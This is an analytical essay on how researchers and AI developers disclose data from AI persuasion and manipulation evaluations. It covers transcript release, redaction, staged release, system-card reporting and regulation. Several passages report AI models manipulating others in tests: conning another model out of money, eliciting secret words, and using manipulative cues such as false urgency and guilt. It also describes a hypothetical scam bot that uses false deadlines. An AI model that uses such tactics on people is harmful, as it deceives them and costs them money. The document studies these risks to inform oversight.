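| Access on request | Restricted files, for approved people who sign an agreement | Use by anonymous attackers | Those by people the holder turns away |
| Analysis by the data holder | Results of programs that outsiders write | Copying of the text | Close reading |
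| Independent verifier | A report by someone who saw everything | Nearly all of them | Those by anyone else |

The right choice depends on which risk the holder is worried about. Someone can still train a model on the material after the names are deleted, and deleting outcome labels does not protect the privacy of a participant who talked about her divorce.

### What the UK institute shared

The UK AI Security Institute and Oxford combined several of these forms when they released material from their 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders. Their online repository holds the data and code needed to reproduce the results, measures derived from the conversations, and 24 example transcripts. Under institute policy, the other transcripts stay private because they contain personal data and someone could use them to train persuasion models.

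The data statement in the first version of *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) included a promise to release the analysis code and enough data to reproduce all the reported results, but did not mention transcripts. Some readers may have assumed that the conversations were included. The later version explains what is missing and why, so critics at least know what to ask for.

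"Reproduce" also has a narrow meaning here, because anyone with the shared files can rerun the analysis of factual claims but has to take the fact-checking program's counts as given.

The institute handled the release of its 2025 experiments similarly. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that all code and replication materials were public. When the study appeared in *Science*, the team clarified that these did not include the raw conversation logs. It gave privacy as its only reason for withholding them, although it had trained a reward model on such logs.

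Careful enough editing could in principle resolve the institute's privacy objection to publishing the conversations. The additional objection in 2026 would remain, because even perfectly anonymised conversations would still be useful for training.

Privacy is much less of a problem when participants only read. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues shared the raw experimental data and the persuasive messages from an earlier study, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. GPT-4 and political communication experts had written the messages, so they contained nothing that a participant had said. A team that wants to publish everything could therefore test written messages, but these are less persuasive than conversations. In the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41% more persuasive than a written message for one model and 52% more for another.

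### What 24 transcripts can show

The 24 examples are 0.13% of the 18,978 conversations. Three of the four experiments covered ten policies and eight kinds of conversation: five with different groups of human persuaders, one with the ordinary AI, one with the slowed-down AI, and one neutral chat. That makes 80 combinations, so at least 56 have no example.

A sample this small gives readers an idea of what the conversations were like, but it is a poor basis for counting anything. Suppose someone reads n randomly chosen transcripts and finds no case of, say, the AI inventing a personal experience. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none is

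r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 24 transcripts, r is 11.7%. The AI could have invented experiences in about 2,200 of the 18,978 conversations, and a reader of the sample could have seen none of them. With 300 transcripts, r falls to 1%. Those 300 would be 1.6% of the conversations, and about half a percent of the number used to train the earlier reward model. If training were the only concern, the institute could release this much more informative sample at little risk, but someone would have to check all 300 transcripts for personal details.

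The formula applies only to random samples. If a team picks the transcripts itself, readers can conclude almost nothing about the rest. A company can pick polite conversations to reassure people, or a research group can pick alarming ones to get attention. A team can also unintentionally make the AI look better than it is. If it publishes only the transcripts that need no redaction, it leaves out conversations in which people talked about their own lives, and those may be the ones in which the AI took advantage of something personal.

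A team can show that it didn't choose:

1. It numbers all the conversations and publishes a hash of the numbered file. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code.
2. It announces that a future public event, such as a lottery draw, will supply a random number.
3. A published program uses that number to select the transcripts.
4. The team releases them and gives a reason for each one it has to hold back.

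A verifier with access to the full file can later recompute the hash and confirm that nobody rearranged the list after the draw. This doesn't prove that the list was complete, so the verifier should also compare its length with the number of conversations reported in the paper.

### A third of the training data is not a third of the risk

The 18,978 conversations are 34% of the 56,283 that trained the 2025 reward model, but the danger could be more or less than a third of what it was.

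Many of the 2026 conversations would be of limited use for training an AI persuader. Human persuaders took part in 6,207 of them, and some of the remaining 12,771 were neutral chats, so the set of conversations in which an AI tried to persuade someone is less than 23% of the size of the earlier training set. In the policy experiments, the AI systems all used the same information-based strategy and argued about only ten policies. The earlier set covered eight strategies and 707 issues, which gave a reward model far more variety to learn from.

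Nobody has established how few labelled conversations are enough for training. The institute's team also has more than the 18,978 in its headline figure, because it first ran a tournament with another 9,475 conversations to find good persuaders among ordinary online workers. The total of 28,453 is about half the size of the earlier training set. If two other research groups each released a similar number, a misuser could combine all three sets, even though each group might have judged its own release too small to matter.

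The ratio also doesn't account for what the labels record. Most of the 2026 conversations are labelled with a change of opinion about a policy, while those in the charity experiment are labelled with an amount of real money. The charity conversations are a minority, but a fraudster would probably learn more from them than from any number of conversations about the state pension age.

### What outsiders can check without the text

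The shared data still allow some demanding checks, such as checks for bias from dropout. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of the people matched with a partner left before giving a final answer. In two of the four experiments, fewer people left the AI and control groups than the groups with human persuaders. This could distort the comparison if the people who left differed from those who stayed.

Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with uneven dropout by calculating Lee bounds, which show how far it could change the result. Suppose, for illustration, that 97% of the AI group finish but only 95% of the human group. The researchers would remove the surplus, about 2% of the AI group's finishers. Removing the people with the highest final ratings gives a lower limit for the AI's lead, and removing those with the lowest gives an upper limit. In the real data, the AI's lead stayed above zero even at the lower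 limit. An outsider can repeat the calculation with only the ratings and group assignments.

Outsiders can also test whether anything about the AI mattered besides the number of claims it made. After adjusting for claims and leaving out the slowed-down AI, the researchers found a difference of less than one percentage point between AI and human persuaders. The 95% confidence interval ran from −3.0 to +1.1, so there may have been no difference. This check depends on accurate claim counts. In 2025, the team tested its counting method by hiring two professional fact-checkers to review 198 messages. Their claim counts correlated with the program's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84. But all 198 messages came from GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show whether the program undercounts the debaters' claims.

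Some decisions can't be checked without the text. For example, the researchers had GPT-4 judge whether participants were engaging properly with the task, and excluded those who failed. Readers would need to see what participants typed to tell whether those judgements were fair.

Even files without text can identify participants. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader and found that none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's. An outsider repeating that analysis needs to know which conversations belonged to the same persuader. The debaters included world champions, and people in competitive debating tend to know each other. If a file listed each debater's titles next to their results, colleagues could see how well a particular champion had done. A team can avoid this by giving persuaders arbitrary codes and publishing their career details only as group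 totals.

### Putting removed information back

Readers can sometimes work out what researchers have removed from a transcript. In a hypothetical scam test, an AI poses as a bank employee, and the researchers delete the sentence in which it explains why the matter is urgent. Readers can still infer the tactic from the participant's next message, "So if I don't read you the code by six, my account stays frozen all weekend?" The researchers could also delete this message and the AI's answer to it, but continuing this way would soon leave little of the conversation.

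An attacker may not need a redacted sentence, because a language model can fill the gap with another plausible threat that may work just as well on a victim. But a researcher checking whether the AI lied needs the exact words. Redacting tactics therefore tends to hinder checking more than misuse, unless the tactic is so unusual that nobody would guess it. Redacting personal details is usually a better trade-off, because few checks depend on details such as the name of a participant's employer.

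Removing the outcome labels has a similar weakness. People often state the result in the conversation ("OK, you've changed my mind"), and a model can estimate it from the rest of the text, though the estimate is less accurate than a recorded rating.

The labels may also be available in another file. Suppose a team publishes all its transcripts without labels, along with a separate table that lists each conversation's topic, number of turns and exact word count, and the person's ratings before and after. Anyone can count the turns and words in a transcript and look for the matching row. Few conversations on the same topic will have exactly the same word count, so most transcripts will match only one row, which reveals their labels. Each file might have been reasonable to publish alone. The UK institute largely avoids this problem because it has published only 24 transcripts that anyone could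 try to match.

Researchers can also publish the riskier measures only as totals. The DebunkBot researchers did this in September 2026, in a corrected release of their archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). They had scores for how strongly the bot used various persuasion strategies in each round of conversation. The corrected files give only the number of conversations with each score, and no free text. Outsiders can see how often the bot used a strategy, but they can't use these totals to test whether people changed their minds more when it did.

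Costello and colleagues also replaced participants' identifiers with codes generated using a value called a salt, which they kept private. Without a secret salt, someone with a list of the original identifiers could run each one through the same procedure and look for matches. The researchers still describe the data as deidentified rather than anonymous because an unusual combination of answers might point to one person. They ask users not to try to identify anyone, but this is not a condition of the licence, which places the data in the public domain.

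The fuller material, including the scores for individual conversations, is in a separate archive. Participants had agreed in advance that data without identifying information could go into online repositories. Splitting the files spares most users from handling details they don't need, but it reduces misuse only if the fuller archive is harder to access. The 2024 files remain available in the first archive's version history.

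### Releasing a dataset in fifths

Staged release is meant to limit the damage if the holder has underestimated the risk. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) planned a staged release of PersuasionBench, a set of tests of how well models write persuasive text and predict which text will do better. The team, based at Adobe, matched about 1.58 million pairs of company tweets with similar content, mostly from the same account and no more than 45 days apart, where one tweet got many more likes. The likes serve as outcome labels, although liking a tweet is a much weaker response than changing one's mind.

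The team planned to publish the tests first, along with an online arena where people could submit models for comparison. It would then release the data in batches of 20% while monitoring how persuasive the submitted models became. At first, people could use the data only in a restricted computing environment that the team controlled. An acceptable-use policy would ban spam, fraud, deception and political campaigning. Privacy was a smaller concern because the team had collected tweets only from business accounts, removed usernames from the text and recorded only total likes.

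The batches were too large to offer much protection. Each would contain about 316,000 pairs. If random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it often does, adding the other four batches would cut the error left after the first by only about 55%. Someone who wanted to train a persuasive model could make a lot of progress with the first batch. A more cautious plan would start with 1% of the data.

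Monitoring the arena would not have revealed much either, because the team would see only the models people chose to submit, and a spammer has no reason to submit one. If scores did rise, the team would have to work out whether its data was the cause or models were improving anyway. By then, other people would already have the batch that caused the problem, unless the sandbox had kept them from copying it.

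Singh and colleagues had also seen the effect they planned to watch for. They reported that smaller models trained on their data outperformed models 13 to 100 times their size on tests of persuasiveness. They would have learned little from an outsider getting the same result.

It is unclear whether the team followed its plan. The project's ratings page, *Persuasion Arena* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024), is online and directs visitors to a dataset for task descriptions, so the team probably released some data. But the page doesn't show whether the data came out in fifths or whether anyone reviewed the scores between batches. A staged release is more credible if the team says in advance what score would make it stop, and publishes a short note after each batch explaining why it is continuing.

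### Who decides who gets access

Someone has to judge requests for restricted access, and it is usually the team whose result is in question. The UK institute funded the 2026 contest, employs several of the researchers and sets the policy on transcripts. It would therefore be deciding whether its own critics may look for mistakes, although this is not evidence of bad faith.

The conditions for access can also exclude people. Czybik and colleagues' terms for sharing their phishing code leave out journalists, for example. Other teams ask applicants to justify their need for the data, which is harder for someone who suspects a problem but doesn't yet know what it is than for someone who wants to recompute a particular number. The researchers who read the DebunkBot transcripts, for example, found things that nobody could have specified in an application.

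A fairer system would have someone outside the team decide who gets access, using published criteria and working to a deadline. The holder could also publish the number of requests and refusals each year. An agreement that bans copying and sharing will deter a university researcher, who has a career to lose, much more than a criminal who lied on the application. Checking who applicants are therefore matters at least as much as the wording of the agreement.

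If the holder doesn't want the text to leave its computers, it can run outsiders' programs on the conversations and have someone check the output before sending it back. The 24 public transcripts from the UK contest would be enough to write and test such a program, for instance one that counts flattering remarks.

The holder has to watch for combinations of harmless-looking requests. Suppose an outsider asks for the average final rating of 200 participants, which is 52.0, and then for the average of the same group without one person, which is 51.9. The missing person's rating is

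(200 × 52.0) − (199 × 51.9) = 71.9

The holder can prevent this by refusing requests for groups that differ by only a few people, or by adding a little random error to each answer. But people who receive only these answers can't read a conversation and notice something odd in it.

An independent verifier can do that reading. A few hundred messages from the UK contest might be enough to settle whether the program undercounts human claims. The public would then have to trust the verifier instead of the researchers, so it matters who chose and paid the verifier, and whether the verifier may publish an unwelcome finding. The consent form also has to allow the verifier to read the messages.

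### A worked release decision

In a hypothetical evaluation, a university team tests whether a chatbot can persuade people to move money to a savings app that doesn't exist. Each of 1,200 participants receives a £5 bonus and can deposit any part of it. Of these, 400 talk with a bot told to use honest arguments, 400 talk with a bot told to use false deadlines and made-up customer reviews, and 400 have a neutral chat. The average deposits are £1.00, £1.60 and £0.60 respectively. Afterwards, the team tells everyone the truth and pays all the bonuses in full. The consent form allows the team to share anonymised conversations with other researchers and an independent verifier, but not with the public.

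| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Headline claim | Publish | It gives no method away, and should include the 60p that people deposited without persuasion |
| Success rates and uncertainty | Publish | Banks and regulators need to know the size of the effect |
| Design and test questions | Publish | Others need them to repeat the study |
| System prompts | Publish both | Anyone could write an instruction to invent deadlines and reviews |
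| Tactic descriptions | Tell banks first, then publish in general terms after 90 days | Banks can use the time to add a warning or a delay to transfers |
| Derived measures | Publish, without exact word counts | Exact counts would let people match ratings to transcripts |
| Transcripts | Share with approved researchers, after redaction | The consent form allows nothing wider |
| Transcripts with outcome labels | Verifier only | They record which words got people to hand over money |
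| Reward model trained on the conversations | Keep private | It would do a fraudster's work, and the team can run it on researchers' test messages |

Publishing the deceptive prompt, though it may look reckless, lets other researchers test whether newer models refuse it. If the team had spent months refining a long script that worked far better than a simple instruction, it could instead publish a summary and share the script on request.

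The public data file needs more care than the table indicates. Approved researchers will have the transcripts, and if they can match them to the ratings in the public file, they will have the labelled set that the team meant to keep for the verifier. Besides leaving out word counts, the team should round each deposit to the nearest pound and check that no combination of the remaining columns identifies a single conversation. Outsiders can then recompute the averages only approximately, so the verifier should confirm the exact figures.

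The verifier's main job is to check whether the "honest" bot made up facts. The team's headline compares honest persuasion with deception, but a bot told to be honest may still invent an interest rate. The verifier reads 150 of that bot's 400 conversations, chosen at random. If none contains an invented fact, the true rate is probably below 2%, and the team can publish the comparison as it stands. If 30 do, the team has to drop the word "honest" from its headline and report how often the bot made things up.

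## What AI developers report in system cards

Companies that sell AI models face the same choices as the hypothetical university team, but a bad result could also delay a product. They usually report their persuasion tests in a system card or in a longer accompanying safety report. OpenAI's cards from late 2024 and early 2025 give many figures but few test materials. Google DeepMind published a short result for its Gemini 3 Pro model and, four months later, a long paper on the same work, so readers can see what the short version left out.

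### OpenAI's four tests

Until April 2025, OpenAI scored its models on four risks, including persuasion, under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks from its models. The possible scores were low, medium, high and critical. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company could release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place, so a high score for persuasion would have stopped a launch.

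In the card for its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) described four persuasion tests and scored the model medium.

| Test | Who or what responded | Result for o1 |
|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | People rating written replies | Roughly an 80–90% chance of a higher rating than a human reply |
| Political messages | People choosing between two messages | Beat GPT-4o in 47.1% of comparisons |
| MakeMePay | GPT-4o, playing the victim of a con artist | Received a payment in 27% of conversations |
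| MakeMeSay | GPT-4o, unaware of a secret word | Roughly 20% better than GPT-4o in the same role |

The first test used posts from r/changemyview, the Reddit forum where the Zurich researchers ran their secret experiment. OpenAI collected old posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models write their own replies. Human raters scored the replies from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 ratings. The raters had not written the posts, so the test measured how persuasive the replies seemed to people other than the poster, not whether they changed the poster's mind.

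OpenAI defines the result as the chance that a random AI reply scores higher than a random human one. On a five-point scale, many pairs will tie. In an invented example where the AI reply wins 69% of the time, ties 25% and loses 6%, the result is 69% if ties count for nothing, about 82% if each counts as half a win, and 94% if each counts as a full win. OpenAI's definition, read literally, gives ties no credit, but readers would need the counts of wins, ties and losses to confirm that. How ties are counted could matter a lot, because OpenAI treated anything above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman.

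In the second test, people saw two short political messages and chose the more persuasive one. The 47.1% win rate against GPT-4o is for a version of o1 without safety measures, because the released version refused to write the messages. OpenAI doesn't say how many comparisons it made. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would be about 44.0% to 50.2%, so the two models might be equally persuasive. With 5,000, it would be about 45.7% to 48.5%, and GPT-4o would probably be more persuasive.

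### One model conning another

The other two tests involved no people. In MakeMePay, OpenAI tells one model to act as a successful con artist and tells the other, GPT-4o, that it has just received $100 and should use it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model playing the con artist and recorded how often GPT-4o paid and what share of the available $100,000 it gave away. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the average payment as a fraction of $100.

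| Con artist | Conversations with a payment | Share of the money obtained | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 without safety measures | 24% | 5% | about $21 |
| o1 as released | 27% | 4% | about $15 |
| Deep research | 36% | 21% | about $58 |
| GPT-4.5 | 57% | under 21% | under $37 |

Deep research is an OpenAI model that searches the web and writes long reports, though it had no web access in this test. The calculation for it combines figures from two system cards, on the assumption that both describe the same run.

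When models played a con artist, GPT-4.5 succeeded most often, at 57%, but deep research took more money. The GPT-4.5 card explains that GPT-4.5 used a strategy of asking for modest sums, such as $2 or $3, which OpenAI's staff found by reading the conversations. The card describes the tactic and quotes one line of it. This gives fraudsters almost no help, since charities have long asked for small donations, but it does help readers, who might otherwise have concluded from the success rate that GPT-4.5 was the most dangerous of the models.

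In MakeMeSay, a model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret word, such as "crate", without saying it first. It wins only if GPT-4o can't guess the word afterwards. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games. Deep research won 24%, less than GPT-4o did in the same role, although it was the best at extracting money in the other game. A model's result in one game is therefore a poor predictor of its result in the other, and an even worse predictor of how it would affect people.

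Comparing scores across cards is also risky because OpenAI updates GPT-4o, and a new version might be harder or easier to fool. The cards identify the victim only as GPT-4o, so a rise from 27% to 57% could partly reflect a change in the victim.

The two games are the easiest of the four tests to check because OpenAI has made both open source, so anyone with access to the models can run them. For the tests with human raters, the cards describe the procedure but don't include the posts, the scoring guide, the individual ratings or the AI's replies. The US and UK safety institutes also tested a version of o1 before its release, but OpenAI left their results out of the card.

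### When a company stops testing

By February 2025, OpenAI had doubts about persuasion tests. It gave deep research a medium score, partly because the model was too slow and expensive to be a good choice for a mass persuasion campaign. It also wrote in the model's system card that real-world risk depends on more than persuasive writing, including factors such as how someone personalises the content, distributes it at scale and presents it to people over time. Influence operations that OpenAI had detected often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance.

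The GPT-4.5 card, from the same month, lists only the two games between models. Readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI ran the ChangeMyView test on GPT-4.5 and left out the result, or didn't run the test.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, told the magazine that the change ignored groups for whom persuasion may be especially dangerous, such as children and people who know little about AI.

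OpenAI had good reason to doubt its tests, since two measured influence over a chatbot and the other two measured people's opinions of short texts. As Simon argues, the difficulty of reaching people also limits what a persuasive model can do. But personalisation, a factor OpenAI said its tests missed, made little difference in the UK institute's 2025 experiments, while an update to GPT-4o made it noticeably more persuasive. A test before release could reveal that kind of change before anyone exploited it, which investigating misuse could not.

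The weaknesses of the old tests were also a reason to build better ones. The UK institute had shown that researchers could measure how much a conversation changes people's views. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own.

When a company runs a persuasion test but keeps the result private, a regulator can still demand it, an independent verifier can inspect it, and the company can publish it later. If the company stops running the test, there is no result to release, and nobody can say whether its next model is more persuasive than the last.

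Outside researchers can fill some of the gap by testing the released product. They usually can't test it before launch, when a bad result could still delay the release. They also can't normally test a version without safety measures, and only that version of o1 would write the political messages. Once a company retires a model, they may be unable to test even the public version.

### Google's first result for Gemini 3 Pro

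Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably follow. The company uses lower "alert thresholds" to detect when a model may be getting close. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still lists manipulation among the risks.

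Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) concluded that the model had not reached this level. The company had tested it on 610 people in the UK. Some talked with an AI that was instructed to change their view and given manipulative techniques it could use. Others read cards with arguments for or against the same position. Everyone could then sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

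Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company said the results "did not near alert thresholds". It did not disclose the thresholds, and it showed effect sizes only in a chart.

Readers can't tell how many people talked with Gemini 3 Pro. The chart's caption gives 421 people in the AI condition and 189 in the control group, but the chart covers both models. If the 421 were split evenly, about 210 people talked with each model. With groups of that size, and an outcome that about 40% of people show, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the models only if the difference is about 13 percentage points or more. There could therefore be a sizeable increase despite the finding of "no significant difference".

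The company also reported, without giving rates, that Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when simply asked to help someone decide. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. The company doesn't name the testers or say how many replies were overtly harmful. The testers examined what the model wrote but didn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

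Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page says that the safety reports contain the full results and the model cards summarize them, but the full results for manipulation came later.

### What the 2026 paper made checkable

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published the longer account, which covers 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and adds finance and health to the subject of public policy. In the finance study, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health study, they chose between two invented food supplements. Afterwards they could commit what they believed was real money, by investing a bonus or giving up part of it for a trial of the supplement.

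The paper gives readers several things to check that the November report did not:

- The number of people in each condition whose belief did or did not change, so that anyone can recompute the effects.
- The wording of the arguments on the control group's cards, the petitions, the fund descriptions and the supplement reviews.
- Results for each subject and country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US, so a test on British participants alone is weak evidence about the rest of the world.
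- Definitions of the eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, and a test of the software that counted them.

In conversations with real people about public policy, the software found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of the AI's replies when the researchers told it to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a position to argue for and told it not to deceive anyone. When another model played the participant, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%, so a company that tested only on simulated people would have reported more than twice as much manipulation from the same model.

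The figure closest to ordinary use, though still not a measure of it, is 1.9%. It comes from simulated conversations in which the AI had to help someone reach a decision and had no position to promote.

The counts also depend on another language model, which looked for cues in each reply. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples. On a harder set, it agreed with human reviewers only 57.3% of the time, and they confirmed about 70% of the cues it had flagged. If reviewers confirmed the same share of all its flags, the 30.3% rate would fall to about 21%, before adding any cues it missed. The true correction is probably smaller because the harder set was full of borderline cases. Someone who knew only the headline rate would have no reason to suspect a problem.

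After the paper's first version came out, the team found an error in how it had filtered the data. Correcting it changed the results on which cues were associated with changes in belief. In the corrected version, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on sources such as the media were associated with more. These are correlations, and the AI may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting, so a manipulator would learn little from the results.

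Akbulut and colleagues say they "aim to" release their data, but they give no date and don't say whether the release will include the conversations. If they release only averages and counts, no one could use them to recheck the software's judgements.

### Why the AI looked weakest on health

King (2026) wrote in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, her announcement of the study, that the AI was least effective at manipulating people on health. The paper supports this if effectiveness means the AI's advantage over the cards. The published counts show how much that advantage depended on the cards themselves.

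The table covers people who started neutral or already leaning towards the AI's position. It shows how many moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement after seeing the cards or after talking with the AI that had been told to manipulate them.

| Subject | After reading cards | After talking with the AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 46.8% | 56.2% | 1.46 |
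| Finance | 16.8% | 49.1% | 4.76 |
| Health | 57.7% | 58.7% | 1.04 |

An odds ratio of 1 means that the AI did no better than the cards. Finance had by far the highest ratio, which made it look like the most worrying subject. Health looked harmless because the health cards worked almost as well as the AI, but a larger share of people strengthened their belief after talking with the AI about health than about finance.

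If the health cards had moved as few people as the finance cards did, the same AI result would have given an odds ratio of

(333 ÷ 234) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) = 7.0

The first fraction gives the number of people whose belief the health AI strengthened and the number whose belief it didn't, and the second gives the same counts for the finance cards. The calculation doesn't prove that the AI is more dangerous on health, because people had never heard of these supplements and almost any information might have moved them.

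Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards did so well because they were presented as reviews from focus groups, with lines such as "Worked in 2 hours!", while the finance cards gave the views of analysts. Participants thought the health chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the finance one, so the AI may also have been worse at the health task.

The results were different for people who initially held the opposing view. After talking with the AI, 65% of them switched sides on finance and 55% on health, compared with 35% and 46% with the cards. The AI's advantage over the cards was larger on finance, whether measured as a difference or a ratio.

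The November report covered none of this. It cleared the model using a policy test in one country, while the capability level refers to high-stakes situations in general. The later finance result shows that a model can have a reassuring result on one subject and a much larger effect on another. It doesn't prove that the decision to clear the model was wrong, since moving imaginary money between two funds is far from severe harm.

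The company more likely withheld the counts, the test materials and the definitions of the tactics because the analysis wasn't ready, or because the safety report was meant to be short, than because they were too dangerous to release. It published all three within four months, and if they had been too dangerous in November, they would probably still have been too dangerous in March.

### Comparing the documents

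| Document | People tested | Figures | Test materials | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 card, December 2024 | Raters in two of four tests | Main results, few counts | Both games open source, the rest described | None from the persuasion tests |
| Deep research card, February 2025 | Raters in one of three tests | Main results, few counts | The same | None from the persuasion tests |
| GPT-4.5 card, February 2025 | None | Main results, few counts | Both games open source | One line quoted |
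| Gemini 3 Pro safety report, November 2025 | 610 in the UK | Effects in a chart, no thresholds | Described | None from the manipulation tests |
| Akbulut and colleagues, March 2026 | 10,101 in three countries | Full counts | Printed | Data release planned |

Only the Gemini safety report describes outside testing in its section on persuasion or manipulation, and it doesn't identify the testers.

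Each company designs its own tests, so readers can't use system cards to rank OpenAI's models against Google's, but outside groups can compare them by giving every model the same test. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by FAR.AI, repeated Kowal and colleagues' test of how often models attempt harmful persuasion. It found that GPT and Claude models had improved and that Gemini had become worse. Google's June 2025 release had done much better than earlier versions on some of the worst topics, so the later decline is a reason to keep testing after a developer has fixed a problem. Like the original test, the repeat measures how willing models are to attempt persuasion, not how well they persuade.

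### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one way to comply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must assess: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and cyberattacks. On manipulation, the code mainly covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Google's experiments only partly fit this description because they tested one-to-one conversations with ordinary participants. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their work only partly addresses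 the manipulation of groups or whole societies.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the regulator receives much more information than the public. Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on its risk assessment, including its evaluations and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. It must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The code does not require companies to publish their prompts or conversations.

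OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework in April 2025, but a few months later it signed a code that requires it to assess manipulation. It may therefore give the AI Office results that it doesn't publish. The absence of a persuasion figure from a later system card would not prove that nobody ran a test.

The AI Act also bans some manipulative uses of AI. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only where the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban doesn't require companies to publish test results.

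US state laws barely cover the subject. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. One kind is theft, including by deception, that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A very large scam that an AI ran on its own could qualify, but a political campaign's use of a chatbot to win votes would not.

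Texas bans AI systems deliberately designed to encourage suicide, violence or crime. The ban covers some of the worst kinds of persuasion, but it doesn't require developers to measure how persuasive their models are or to tell the public.

### Commercial reasons for silence and for boasting

Under OpenAI's old framework, a high persuasion score would have blocked a release. This gave the company a reason to prefer tests its models would pass, and later to drop the category. Etzioni raised this suspicion when he wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue. There is no direct evidence for it, and OpenAI had already published sensible criticisms of its own tests. Commercial motives and flawed tests could also both explain the decision, because a company may notice flaws more easily in a test that could stop a launch.

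Cost is a less convincing excuse. If each of Google's 610 participants had taken 20 minutes at £12 an hour and received a £3 bonus, Google would have paid them about £4,300 in total. Staff time would cost much more, and a delayed launch might too, but a company that spends heavily on training a model can afford the experiment.

Companies also have reasons to advertise persuasive power. Customers in sales and marketing may want a persuasive model, and an alarming result can make a company look technically advanced and responsible. In a section about risk, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 card describes the model's performance on the two games as "state-of-the-art", a phrase companies use to promote their products.

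King's announcement has a similar problem. She calls Google's work the first "empirically validated toolkit" for measuring this kind of manipulation in the real world, but warns in the same post that the study took place in a controlled laboratory setting and doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour. The paper is more careful than the announcement and includes the counting software's poor result on hard cases.

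Some disclosures are more credible because they go against the company's interest. Google gained nothing commercially by reporting that Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than its predecessor. OpenAI could have reported that GPT-4.5 took less money than deep research without mentioning that GPT-4.5 succeeded far more often. These disclosures don't show that either company published every unflattering result, but readers can give them more weight than a general assurance of safety.

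If Google published the alert threshold before the test, it could not move the threshold after seeing a bad result, or call a result reassuring without showing how far below the threshold it fell. A threshold for the average change in people's beliefs would not help a manipulator, so the risk of misuse is a poor reason to keep it secret.
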